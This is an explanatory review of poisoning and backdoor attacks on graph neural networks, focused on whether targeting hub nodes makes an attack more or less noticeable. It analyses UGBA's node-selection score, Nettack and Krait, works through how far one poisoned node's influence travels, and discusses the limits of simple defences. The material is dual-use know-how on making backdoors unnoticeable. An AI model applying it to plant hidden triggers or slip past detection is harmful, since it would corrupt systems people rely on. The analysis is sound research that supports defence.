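# Poisoning attacks on graph neural networks that target hub nodes, and how detectable they are

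## How graph neural networks work and what poisoning them means

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that follow one another. It makes a prediction about each item from that item's own description and the descriptions of the items linked to it. The links usually improve the predictions, but they also let an attacker who changes one item alter what the model computes for its neighbours. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data before the model learns from them. Highly connected items, or hubs, are the obvious targets, though papers on these attacks commonly warn that corrupting a hub also exposes the attack.

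### Graphs, hubs and node classification

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join pairs of nodes. In a citation network, each node is a paper, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, though most experiments ignore the direction of the citation. Each node also has features, typically a record of which words the paper contains. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours.

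Degrees vary widely within one network. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, note that the degree distribution of real networks often resembles a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $d$ falls off roughly as $d^{-\alpha}$. In a citation network like this, most papers have a handful of links and a few, the hubs, have very many. No standard cut-off separates a hub from a merely well-cited paper, so each study sets its own.

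The usual task is node classification, in which a model uses the whole graph and the known classes of a few nodes to predict the classes of the rest. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used 20 labelled papers per class, or 60 in total, to train a model on a network of 19,717 medical papers. With so few labels, a single false one makes up a sixtieth of the labels used for training.

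Links help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to have similar features or the same class. Earlier methods added a penalty to the training objective for giving linked nodes different outputs. Kipf and Welling dropped the penalty because a link can carry information other than similarity, but averaging over neighbours still works best where homophily holds. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, gives fraud as an example where it does not. Fraudulent accounts link to legitimate ones for cover, so averaging obscures the signs of fraud, and the model can do worse than one that ignores links.

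### Two ways of averaging over neighbours

Each layer of a graph neural network updates every node's list of numbers. It takes a weighted combination of the node's own list and its neighbours' lists, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights $W$, and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. The main designs weight the neighbours differently, and the difference is large for hubs.

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) uses symmetric normalisation. Write $d_v$ for the degree of node $v$, $N(v)$ for its neighbours and $h_v$ for its current numbers. The layer computes

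$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\Big).$$

The ones are added because each node also counts as its own neighbour. The degree of the sender $u$ is in the denominator, so a hub's contribution to any single neighbour shrinks as the hub's degree grows.

The alternative is a plain mean. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, the paper that introduced the GraphSAGE model, describe a layer of this kind:

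$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W \cdot \frac{1}{d_v+1} \sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} h_u\Big).$$

Only the receiver's degree matters now. Every neighbour counts equally, hub or not.

Suppose paper A has three neighbours. Two are ordinary papers, B and C, with three links each, and the third is a hub, H, with 99 links. Suppose also that every neighbour of H has three links. The weights in one layer are then as follows.

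| Contribution | GCN weight | Plain-mean weight |
|---|---|---|
| From B to A | $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4} = 0.25$ | $1/4 = 0.25$ |
| From H to A | $1/\sqrt{100\cdot 4} = 0.05$ | $1/4 = 0.25$ |
| From A to H | $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 100} = 0.05$ | $1/100 = 0.01$ |

If an attacker sets H's feature value to 1 and every other paper's is 0, A's new value before the learned weights are applied is 0.05 under the GCN rule and 0.25 under the plain mean. If the attacker corrupted B instead, A's value would be 0.25 under both. Corrupting the hub H therefore affects A one-fifth as much as corrupting the ordinary paper B in a GCN, and equally in a plain-mean model, although H has 99 neighbours to affect and B has three. Hamilton and colleagues call the difference between the two rules a minor normalisation constant, which is fair for nodes of similar degree. But the weights differ by a factor of $\sqrt{(d_u+1)/(d_v+1)}$,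 which is large when a hub is linked to a paper with few links.

Most models stack two layers, so a node's prediction depends only on the part of the graph within two steps of it. Unlike the formula above, the full GraphSAGE system keeps a node's own numbers separate from the neighbourhood average. It also draws a random sample of neighbours, 25 at one layer and 10 at the other in the original experiments, so it uses only a small part of a hub's neighbourhood at a time.

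### The graphs that researchers attack

Five public datasets recur in this literature. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks where the task is to predict a paper's subject. Flickr is a network of photographs. Its edges connect images that share something, such as a location, a gallery or a commenting user, and its seven classes come from merged image tags. OGB-arxiv is the citation network of computer science papers on the arXiv preprint server, sorted into 40 subject areas.

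| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Mean degree | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 4.0 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 449,878 | 10.1 | 7 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.7 | 40 |

The sizes of the three small networks come from Kipf and Welling, and the size of OGB-arxiv comes from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020). *Open Graph Benchmark* also found that a model using only each paper's text classified 55.5% of the test papers correctly, while a GCN, which also used the links, classified 71.7% correctly.

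Published edge counts for the same graph can differ. *GraphSAINT* (2019), which introduced the Flickr graph in this form, lists 899,756 edges, while *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (2022) lists 449,878. The first figure is exactly double the second, so it evidently counts each edge from both ends. Versions of the small networks also differ. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected piece of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes, and used a variant of Cora with 2,810. A degree cut-off taken from one study may therefore pick out different nodes in another.

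A bigger reservation about the citation networks is their size. Bahi describes them as now too small to tell good models apart. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks under the same rules. They point out that even OGB-arxiv is small by industry standards, yet only three of the attacks finished on it within their 120-hour limit.

### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

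In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before the model trains on it. In an evasion attack, the model has already trained on clean data, and the attacker alters the graph on which it makes predictions. This distinction is less sharp for graphs than for images because the nodes awaiting prediction are often already in the graph during training, without labels (the transductive setting), so tampering with them also changes the training data. In the inductive setting, new nodes arrive after training, as when new users join a social network. Poisoning tends to do somewhat more damage. When Ngo and colleagues allowed the attack Nettack a single change per node, four undefended models misclassified an average of 27.8% of the attacked nodes under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning across three citation networks.

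Attacks also differ in purpose. Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues introduced, targets one node at a time. At each step it adds or removes an edge or changes a feature, choosing the permitted change that pushes the target furthest towards a wrong class. Other attacks aim to reduce the model's overall accuracy. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) credits Zügner and Günnemann with the first of these, Metattack, which works by altering the training graph.

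In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks some training nodes, attaches a trigger to each (a small pattern, usually a few added nodes) and labels them with a chosen target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. Later, the attacker can attach a trigger to any node to make the model assign it to the target class, while nodes without a trigger get their normal predictions. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social network that trains a model to spot malicious users from other users' reports. An attacker can plant labels by filing false reports and plant triggers by linking fake accounts to real users.

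Every attack has a budget, which limits how much the attacker can change. Nettack's budget caps the total number of edge and feature changes, while a backdoor's caps the number of poisoned nodes and the size of the trigger. Dai and colleagues allowed 10 poisoned nodes on Cora, 40 on Pubmed, 80 on Flickr and 160 on OGB-arxiv, with at most three nodes per trigger. The attacker normally has the training data but does not know the model, so the attacker develops the attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model trained on the same data. Dai and colleagues used a two-layer GCN as their surrogate and then tested the attack on three different architectures.

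Two numbers describe the outcome of a backdoor attack. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test nodes without a trigger. In 2023, Dai and colleagues' attack, UGBA, had a success rate of 96.6% on OGB-arxiv and left clean accuracy at 64.1%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on the untouched graph. The success rate is above zero even without a backdoor, because a model will put some nodes in the target class anyway. With seven classes, that could easily be one in seven.

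### Poisoned, victim and attachment hubs

A hub can enter an attack in three different capacities, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

A poisoned hub is part of the training data that the attacker has falsified. The important questions are how far the effects of the false data spread and who might notice them. The hub's role as a poisoned node matters when a backdoor attacker chooses which nodes to relabel.

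A hub is hard to attack as a victim node, the node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. In the worked example, A supplies about a hundredth of the input to H under either rule, so one false neighbour hardly affects H. Ngo and colleagues took the ten correctly classified test nodes of highest degree in each run and found that only 5% to 28% were misclassified after poisoning, with no defence in place. They also argue that earlier evaluations made the attacks look more effective than they are by including too few such nodes. These results have no bearing on whether a poisoned hub is effective or conspicuous.

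The attachment node is the node at the other end of an edge that the attacker adds to a victim. If an attacker links paper A to a node that had a single link before, the new edge has a GCN weight of $1/\sqrt{3\cdot 5}$, about 0.26. If the new neighbour is a hub like H, the weight is $1/\sqrt{101\cdot 5}$, about 0.04. An attack tuned on a GCN should therefore favour low-degree attachment nodes, and *DeepInsight* (2021) reports that pattern in Nettack on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. On a denser network of political blogs, where low-degree nodes are scarce, Nettack tended instead to give the victim more neighbours in common with other nodes. The larger edge weights seem to explain the preference for low-degree nodes, without assuming that the attack is designed to avoid detection.

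Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Zügner and colleagues call the victim node the "target" and the nodes the attacker controls "attackers", while Ngo and colleagues use "victim" for the model.

### Three meanings of "noticeable"

Authors call an attack noticeable or unnoticeable in at least three senses, and a defender needs different things to check each.

Poisoning is detectable in one sense if it lowers clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary nodes. To notice the drop, a defender needs test labels the attacker could not alter and an estimate of what the accuracy should be. Experimenters can get that estimate by training the same model on the clean graph, but the operator of a poisoned system has only the poisoned result. An operator who sees 64.1% on OGB-arxiv has no reason for alarm without knowing that the model could have reached 65.5%. Yang, Li and Li (2024),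 in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, list retraining on verified clean data among the defences open to someone with full access to the model, but this requires having such data.

An attack might also change whole-graph statistics, such as the degree distribution, even if no single node looks odd. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) explains that such statistics are checked because a small budget does not by itself make a change unnoticeable. Nettack rejects any edge change that would move the degree distribution too far from that of the original graph, and *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) describes the same constraint in Metattack. A defender needs the original graph to make this comparison, and someone who collected the data from the web after the attack does not have it. An operator with dated snapshots can approximate the comparison, although legitimate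 growth between snapshots also changes the statistics.

Poisoning can also show up as local anomalies, which are nodes or edges that look wrong beside their surroundings. The defender can look for these in the suspect graph alone, without a clean copy or trusted labels, but needs an assumption about what is normal, commonly homophily. Dai and colleagues tested a simple check that deletes the 10% of edges whose endpoints have the least similar features. The check cut the success rate of GTA, an earlier backdoor attack, from 94.8% to 1.4% on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes. GTA had barely changed clean accuracy, which was 65.6% with the attack and 65.5% without it, so a defender who monitored only accuracy would not have detected the attack.

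The check removes a tenth of the edges from every graph, poisoned or clean, and raises no alarm in either case, so its deletions don't show whether a graph was attacked. It also relies on homophily, the tendency of similar nodes to link. In a fraud network, dissimilar accounts routinely link, so many of the edges it removes would be genuine.

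## The argument that poisoned hubs give an attack away

Dai and colleagues argued against poisoning hubs in a few sentences of their 2023 paper on the backdoor attack UGBA. They reasoned that a false label on a hub spoils the predictions for its many neighbours, and that the drop in accuracy gives the attack away. They didn't claim that a poisoned hub itself looks strange. Designers of later attacks have borrowed the argument.

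### Why an attacker wants typical nodes

Most earlier backdoor attacks on graphs chose their poisoned nodes at random. Dai and colleagues object that this wastes the budget, because several of the chosen nodes may come from the same group and give the model much the same information. The attacker then has to poison more nodes. On OGB-arxiv, the earlier attack GTA succeeded on 37.4% of triggered nodes when it poisoned 80 nodes and 72.4% when it poisoned 400, well short of what it achieved with 2,400. Dai and colleagues regard a large number of poisoned nodes as a risk in itself, though they didn't test a defence that looks for one.

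At least one group of researchers had already treated hubs as the best nodes to poison, rather than choosing nodes at random. Yu Sheng and colleagues' 2021 attack, GBAST, picked nodes with high degree and high closeness centrality, which means a short average distance to the rest of the graph.

Dai and colleagues preferred representative nodes, those with typical features and typical surroundings. They offered the intuition that if a model learns to put a typical node with a trigger in the target class, it will probably do the same with the many nodes that resemble it. By this reasoning, an attacker with ten false labels to place in a citation network would do better to spread them over typical papers from different fields than to use them all on ten similar papers in one field.

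The authors write that the most typical node of a group may have a high degree. A false label on such a hub may reduce accuracy significantly, because the harm spreads to its neighbours, and this "may make the attack noticeable". The authors qualify each step with "may" and neither cite nor measure anything to support it. They could have checked the first step by comparing the degrees of the most typical nodes with those of the rest.

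The second step is vague about how the harm spreads. In the layers described earlier, nodes pass features along edges, not labels. A false label affects the model only through training, by shifting the learned weights until the model assigns the poisoned node to the target class. Those weights apply to every node in the graph. The hub's neighbours might be harmed more than other nodes because they share features with it, or because the trigger's features reach them through the hub, but the argument holds only if one of these effects is large.

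The last step of the argument requires someone to notice the drop, but an operator with no clean model for comparison could easily think a drop of a point or two is normal.

A poisoned hub might even be harder to detect than a poisoned node with few neighbours if the detector measures only graph structure. UGBA joins each trigger to its poisoned node with one new edge. That edge raises the degree of a node with three neighbours by a third, but that of a node with 50 neighbours by only 2%.

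### What UGBA optimises

The attacker in UGBA chooses the set of poisoned nodes and a trigger generator, a small neural network that designs a trigger to suit each node's features. The attacker wants a model trained on the poisoned graph to put as many triggered nodes as possible in the target class. To estimate how many that would be, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the correct labels of the clean nodes and the false labels of the poisoned ones. The attacker can't see the eventual test nodes, so the estimate uses nodes from the training graph instead.

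Besides keeping to the budget, the attacker must make sure that every edge inside a trigger, and the edge that joins the trigger to the poisoned node, connects nodes with similar features. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. The minimum is 0.5 for Cora, Pubmed and Flickr, and 0.8 for OGB-arxiv, where ordinary edges already join very similar papers.

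Node degree is not part of this problem. The attacker also wants the poisoned model to behave normally on nodes without triggers, but the objective doesn't measure this. Clean accuracy affects the optimisation only because the surrogate trains partly on correct labels. In the formal statement, then, an attack is unnoticeable if it poisons few nodes and its trigger edges resemble ordinary edges, so an attacker could satisfy every constraint while poisoning only hubs.

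Choosing the nodes and training the generator together would take too much computation, so Dai and colleagues choose the nodes first and then train the generator with those nodes fixed. They choose the nodes with a separate heuristic that includes the degree penalty, which disfavors hubs. Because this choice comes first, it also does not account for how well a trigger would work on any particular node.

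### How UGBA chooses its nodes

The selection has four steps.

1. The attacker trains a GCN on the correct labels and keeps the list of numbers it computes for each node, called the node's representation. Grouping nodes by their raw features would be simpler but would ignore the links.
2. The attacker takes the nodes that have no training label and sorts them by the class the GCN predicts for them, leaving out the target class.
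3. Within each remaining class, the attacker runs K-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a fixed number of clusters, each around a centre. Working class by class keeps the selection diverse.
4. The attacker scores every node in a cluster and takes the same number of nodes from each cluster.

The candidates start without labels, so the attacker adds false labels rather than overwriting true ones. A defender who compared the labels with an old copy would find extra entries but no changed ones.

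For a node $v$ with representation $h_v$, in a cluster with centre $c$, the score is

$$m(v) = \lVert h_v - c \rVert + \lambda \cdot \deg(v).$$

The first term is the node's distance from the centre, so a small value means a representative node. The second term is the node's degree multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ (lambda), which sets how much degree counts. With a budget of $\Delta$ poisoned nodes, $C$ classes and $K$ clusters per class, the number of nodes taken from each cluster is

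$$n = \frac{\Delta}{(C-1)K}.$$

On OGB-arxiv, 160 poisoned nodes spread over 39 non-target classes is about four per class. On Cora, ten nodes over six non-target classes is fewer than two per class. Each class has two clusters, so the formula gives less than one node per cluster, and the result must be rounded.

The score has no cut-off for what counts as a hub. It compares nodes only with others in the same cluster, so if every node in a cluster has a high degree, the attacker still poisons some of them. The two terms also have different units. Distances depend on how the GCN scales its representations, while degrees are counts that can reach the hundreds, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one graph may let degree outweigh distance in another. The paper doesn't report the value of $\lambda$ or results for different values.

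### The printed rule picks the wrong nodes

The argument is for poisoning representative nodes that do little harm. Such nodes are close to the centre and have few neighbours, so both terms of the score are small. The attacker should therefore poison the nodes with the lowest scores. But in the paper, the attacker takes the nodes with the highest scores in each cluster, and the description of the algorithm in the appendix also uses the word "highest".

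Four imaginary nodes in one cluster show how much this matters. A is a hub very near the centre, B is an ordinary node almost as near, C is an ordinary node far away, and D is a hub far away.

| Node | Distance | Degree | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5.10 | 50.10 |
| B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
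| C | 0.9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 2.90 |
| D | 0.8 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 4.80 | 40.80 |
| **Lowest score** | | | A | B | B | C |
| **Highest score** | | | C | D | A | A |

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, B has the lowest score, which fits the argument, since B is nearly as typical as A and has far fewer neighbours. D, a remote hub, has the highest score. It represents the cluster poorly and, if the argument is right, poisoning it would also risk exposing the attack.

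Under the lowest-score rule, $\lambda$ penalizes degree. When $\lambda$ is zero, degree doesn't count and the attacker picks A, the central hub. The attacker switches to B once $\lambda$ passes about 0.0021, where the two scores are equal ($0.1 + 50\lambda = 0.2 + 3\lambda$). Above 0.7, having one neighbour fewer than B outweighs C's greater distance, and the attacker picks C, which isn't representative at all.

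Under the highest-score rule, the same term rewards hubs instead of penalizing them, so raising $\lambda$ makes the attacker more likely to choose them. The attacker picks C when $\lambda$ is zero, D once $\lambda$ passes about 0.0026, and A, the biggest hub of the four, once $\lambda$ passes 0.07.

The most likely explanation is a writing error. Either "highest" should read "lowest", or the score is missing a minus sign in front of both terms, and both corrections give the same ranking. *Attack by Yourself* (2024), which presents another backdoor attack, summarises UGBA as choosing representative nodes, which fits either correction. But that summary describes the method's purpose and can't show which nodes the program chose.

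The answer affects how to interpret UGBA's high success rates, which came from whichever nodes the program selected. If those were the low scorers, the attack worked with typical nodes of modest degree. If they were the high scorers, it worked with remote hubs, which would count against the reasoning behind the score. The code that Dai and colleagues released has a folder of the selected nodes for each dataset, so anyone can look up their degrees to check whether the program tended to select hubs or avoid them.

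### How the argument spread

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reused the score almost unchanged in *Backdoor Graph Condensation*. Graph condensation replaces a large training graph with a small synthetic one that trains a model nearly as well. One such method shrinks the 153,932 training nodes of a graph drawn from the Reddit forum to 154. In their attack, a malicious company does the condensing and plants triggers in the large graph before shrinking it. The paper uses the same clustering, formula and instruction to take the highest scores, and it cites UGBA for the formula, so it repeats the inconsistency.

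Dai and colleagues feared that poisoning hubs would get the attack noticed, whereas Wu and colleagues fear that false labels on high-degree nodes will make the condensed graph less useful. This concern suits their setting, because the customer receives only the synthetic nodes, not the original graph, and so cannot inspect a poisoned hub. The customer could notice a badly chosen hub only through a fall in accuracy.

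Wu and colleagues compared their full selection method with random choice, but they never tested it with only the degree term removed. On the Reddit graph, with one of the condensation methods, they found that raising the number of poisoned nodes from 130 to 230 lowered clean accuracy from 85.7% to 85.4%. This result concerns how many nodes the attacker poisons, and the claim about the degree of those nodes is based on UGBA.

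Song, Singh and Palanisamy (2024) also cite UGBA in *Krait*, but they state its claim more firmly. Dai and colleagues wrote that a false label on a high-degree node may significantly reduce performance, while Song and colleagues write that putting triggers on such nodes "will largely degrade" it. They also attribute the damage to the trigger instead of the false label, and they add no measurement that would justify either change.

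Their attack targets graph prompt tuning, a way of adapting a pre-trained model to a new task by attaching small learned subgraphs, called prompts, to its inputs. The attacker disguises triggers as prompts. The choice of nodes is nearly the opposite of UGBA's, because Song and colleagues want nodes near the boundary between classes, which are easy to push across. They look for nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to a single class other than the node's own. If $s$ is the share of a node's neighbours in its own class, $p_y$ the share in class $y$, and $C$ the number of classes, the score is

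$$(1 - s)\sum_{y}\left|p_y - \frac{1}{C}\right|.$$

The attacker ranks nodes by this score and takes those with the highest scores, which in this case is consistent with the reasoning. In the text, the filter for low degree is optional, but the printed algorithm always applies it, considering only nodes whose degree is at or below a preset threshold. Song and colleagues don't give the threshold or compare the attack with and without the filter.

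It isn't clear that *Krait* needs a degree penalty. UGBA penalised degree because its search for central nodes might lead it to hubs, but *Krait* doesn't search for them. Its score probably already favours low-degree nodes. With seven classes, the highest possible score is 12/7, or about 1.71, and a node with a single neighbour reaches it whenever that neighbour belongs to another class. A hub with 50 neighbours reaches it only if all 50 belong to the same other class, which should be rare in a network where linked nodes tend to share a class.

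Song and colleagues also observe that the neighbourhoods of poisoned nodes typically have a higher average degree than clean ones, which they link to the use of prompts as triggers. They suggest that defenders watch for nodes that combine a high average degree with unusually confident predictions. But they add that high-degree nodes tend to get confident predictions anyway, so filtering them out could damage the model. The warning sign comes from the trigger and can appear even when the attacker has avoided hubs.

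*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* describes an attack that also favours low-degree nodes but leaves the poisoned nodes' true labels in place. It picks nodes that already belong to the target class, that the model is unsure about and that have few neighbours, to limit harm to other clean nodes. UGBA's reasoning doesn't apply directly because there are no false labels, so any damage to the neighbours would have to come from the altered features.

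Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of the claim in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*. Part of their work deals with classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, where each graph has one label and the trigger occupies a few of its nodes. They write that existing attacks choose important nodes, for example those with a high degree, "leading to easy detection and defense". They give no citation or measurement for this statement, so at that point it is an assumption. UGBA's mechanism can't support it in whole-graph classification either, because a hub's neighbours have no predictions of their own to spoil.

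Dong and colleagues' description of existing attacks is also doubtful. GBAST did favour high-degree nodes. But just before making the claim, Dong and colleagues discuss three earlier attacks. According to Song and colleagues, two of these put triggers on random nodes and the third picks the least important nodes.

Dong and colleagues' own solution for whole graphs is to choose a fixed proportion of nodes at random as triggers and change only their features. In their example, a molecule of ten atoms gets two trigger atoms at a proportion of 20%. Random choice removes the preference for hubs but can still select them. In a star-shaped molecule with one central atom bonded to nine others, two random picks would include the central atom one time in five.

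## Theory: how far one poisoned node's effect travels

A poisoned hub can harm other predictions through its altered features or its false label. Dai and colleagues were concerned about false labels, which act only through training. Features, which travel along edges, are the simpler case.

### Altered features

Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours with three links each. As in the earlier example of papers A and H, each neighbour gives the hub a weight of about 0.05 in a GCN and 0.25 with a plain mean, so the hub's total weights are about 5 and 25. An ordinary node with three links, whose neighbours also have three, has a total of 0.75 under either rule. The hub's reach is therefore nearly seven times the ordinary node's in a GCN and 33 times in a plain-mean model.

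In general, if a node has degree $d$ and all its neighbours have degree $k$, the totals are

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{(d+1)(k+1)}}\ \text{(GCN)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d}{k+1}\ \text{(plain mean)}.$$

The GCN total grows roughly with the square root of $d$, and the plain-mean total grows in proportion to $d$. Both shrink as the neighbours' own degrees rise. A hub whose 100 neighbours have 100 links each passes on a total of 0.99 under either rule, which is less than a node with three neighbours passes on if those neighbours have no other links (1.06 in a GCN and 1.5 with a plain mean). Degree therefore predicts reach poorly in a network where hubs link mainly to other hubs.

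With two layers, the weight from one node to another is the product of the weights along each two-step path, summed over all such paths. Suppose each of the first hub's neighbours links to two further nodes, that these also have three links, and that no two neighbours link to the same further node. The hub now affects 300 nodes, while an ordinary node in similar surroundings affects nine. But the hub's total weight on other nodes falls from 5.0 with one layer to 3.8 with two in a GCN, and from 25 to 19 with a plain mean, while the ordinary node's total stays at 0.75. The hub's total falls because one of each neighbour's three links leads back to the hub, and the weight from a neighbour to the hub is only 0.05 in a GCN and 0.01 with a plain mean.

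More layers would hardly change the comparison. In a connected graph, as layers are added, the ratio between two nodes' totals approaches the ratio of their degrees (each plus one) under a plain mean, and the square root of that ratio in a GCN. For degrees of 100 and 3, these limits are 25.3 and 5.0, which the two-layer example already reaches.

This is relevant to one explanation of degree bias, the tendency of graph neural networks to do better on well-connected nodes. In *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024) surveyed 38 papers and found five that attribute the bias to hubs gaining influence as layers are added. Subramonian et al. doubt this explanation because the bias already appears in three-layer networks.

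A model's designer can also limit a hub's influence. Jeong and Donnat (2022), in *Tuning the Geometry of Graph Neural Networks*, tested averages that discount each neighbour by a power $\alpha$ of its degree. With $\alpha=1$, the hub in the example would pass 0.013 to each neighbour and 1.3 in total, instead of 25. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy on Cora only slightly, from 78.1% to 77.1%, and on the Amazon Photo network accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.5%. Jeong and Donnat weren't studying attacks, but their results suggest that a defender could limit the effect of poisoned features on hubs with little loss of accuracy.

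### From reach to wrong predictions

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, turned the plain-mean total into a score for choosing which nodes to attack. Let $M_{ji}$ be $1/(d_j+1)$ if $i$ is a neighbour of $j$ or $j$ itself, and zero otherwise. For a model with $L$ layers, node $i$ has the importance score

$$I_i=\sum_j \big[M^L\big]_{ji}.$$

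$M$ also describes a random walk that at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays put, with equal chances. The score is the sum, over all starting nodes, of the probability that a walk of $L$ steps ends at $i$. In the two-layer example, the hub scores 19.2 and the ordinary node 1.0, including each node's effect on itself.

Ma and colleagues proved that if an attacker adds a fixed small change to the features of node $i$, the expected rise in the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is proportional to $I_i$. The proof needs strong assumptions, such as that every path through the neural network is equally likely to be active. The attacker can compute $I_i$ from the graph alone, without access to the model. Ma and colleagues study an evasion attack, and they don't let the attacker change the nodes of highest degree.

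In an attack on a GCN on Citeseer, the loss rose almost linearly with the size of the change, as the theory predicts, but the fall in accuracy soon levelled off. A corrected version of the attack method raised the loss least of all the methods compared but lowered accuracy most. These results can differ because the loss keeps rising as a wrong prediction becomes more wrong, whereas accuracy counts each error once.

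A follow-up paper gives a more exact account. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, show that, under a similar assumption, an attack on a set of nodes $S$ changes node $j$'s prediction when

$$\sum_{i\in S}\big[M^L\big]_{ji}>\theta_j.$$

The threshold $\theta_j$ is the correct class's lead over its rival, divided by how strongly the altered features push towards that rival.

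Corrupting a hub can change more or fewer predictions than corrupting an ordinary node, depending on the thresholds. In the two-layer plain-mean example, the hub's effect on any other node is at most 0.065, and the ordinary node's effect on each of its neighbours is 0.125. If every threshold is 0.1, corrupting the hub changes no other node's prediction, while corrupting the ordinary node changes three. If every threshold is 0.06, corrupting the hub changes 300 other nodes' predictions, and corrupting the ordinary node changes nine. The hub's total effect is 25 times larger in both cases, so an attacker who knows only the totals can't tell which node to corrupt to change more predictions.

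Finding the set of nodes that changes the most predictions is a version of influence maximisation, a problem first posed about the spread of ideas through social networks. Ma and colleagues prove that if small thresholds are more common than large ones, returns diminish in expectation, meaning that an extra node adds no more to a large set than to a smaller one. Without that condition, returns can increase. For example, two hubs could together push a shared neighbour past a threshold of 0.1 that neither reaches alone. To check the condition, Ma and colleagues trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and plotted the thresholds for randomly chosen nodes. In most cases, larger thresholds were rarer.

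Poisoning several hubs in the same part of the graph has diminishing returns, which is a reason to spread the budget out. On an artificial network with four communities, the most effective methods selected nodes from all four. UGBA's clustering also spreads out the nodes it selects, but for a different reason.

### How a false label acts

For labels, the calculation is exact in a model with one layer and no nonlinear function. Write $z_u$ for the weighted average of the features of $u$ and its neighbours. The model multiplies $z_u$ by a matrix $W$ to get one score per class, then converts the scores into probabilities $p_u$. Suppose the attacker gives node $h$ a false label, written as a list $y$ with a 1 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. With the standard cross-entropy loss, one training step of size $\eta$ on this node changes the weights to

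$$W-\eta\,(p_h-y)\,z_h^{\top}.$$

Multiplying by $z_u$ gives the change in the scores of any other node $u$:

$$-\eta\,(p_h-y)\,(z_h\cdot z_u).$$

Suppose the model gives $h$ class probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the false label is the third class. Then $p_h-y$ is $(0.8,\ 0.1,\ -0.9)$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $z_h\cdot z_u=2$, the step lowers $u$'s score for the first class by 0.16 and raises its score for the third by 0.18. If $z_h\cdot z_u$ is zero, the step doesn't change $u$'s scores.

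The formula contains no term for whether $h$ and $u$ are linked. A distant paper that uses the same words as $h$, and cites papers that do, is harmed as much as a neighbour would be. Neighbours are still likely to be harmed more than most nodes, because under homophily their features resemble those of $h$, and their averages include some of the same nodes as $h$'s.

*How Graph Neural Networks Learn* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) generalises the formula to models trained by gradient descent. It replaces $z_h\cdot z_u$ with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far changing the model's weights to suit one node also moves the prediction for another. In a case the paper works out, where no two nodes share any features, the kernel for a one-layer linear model with symmetric edge weights is the matrix of those edge weights multiplied by itself. This gives the same numbers as the two-layer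 feature calculation. In a GCN, a false label on the hub thus affects a neighbour with a weight of 0.013 and a node two steps away with 0.012, for a total of 3.8.

So a false label can act much as if it travelled along edges. To test how close the resemblance is, Yang and colleagues dropped the neural network and spread the errors at labelled nodes through the graph using a power of the edge matrix, with no features or learned weights. This classified 70.1% of the OGB-arxiv test papers correctly, against 71.7% for a trained graph neural network. The result makes Dai and colleagues' claim that a hub's neighbours bear much of the harm more plausible than the mechanism alone suggests, at least where linked nodes tend to share a class.

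Yang and colleagues also analyse deeper networks that do all their averaging at the end. In these networks, the kernel has an extra term that connects every node to every other, however far apart. For a single averaging step with GCN weights, that term is five times as large for the hub as for the ordinary node.

A poisoned hub's effect on other nodes depends on how long the model trains. Suppose again that nodes share no features. With a plain mean, the hub's $z_h$ is an average of 101 unrelated lists, so it is a short vector, and one training step on it changes other nodes' scores very little. But fitting the hub's false label takes about 25 times as many steps as fitting an ordinary node's, and each step shifts the neighbours' scores a little further. If training continues until the false label fits, and no other label interferes, the total shift in other nodes' scores is 100 times the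 shift at the hub itself, compared with three times for the ordinary node.

| What the attacker changes | Hub, GCN | Hub, plain mean | Ordinary node, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features, one layer | 5.0 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Features, two layers | 3.8 | 19 | 0.75 |
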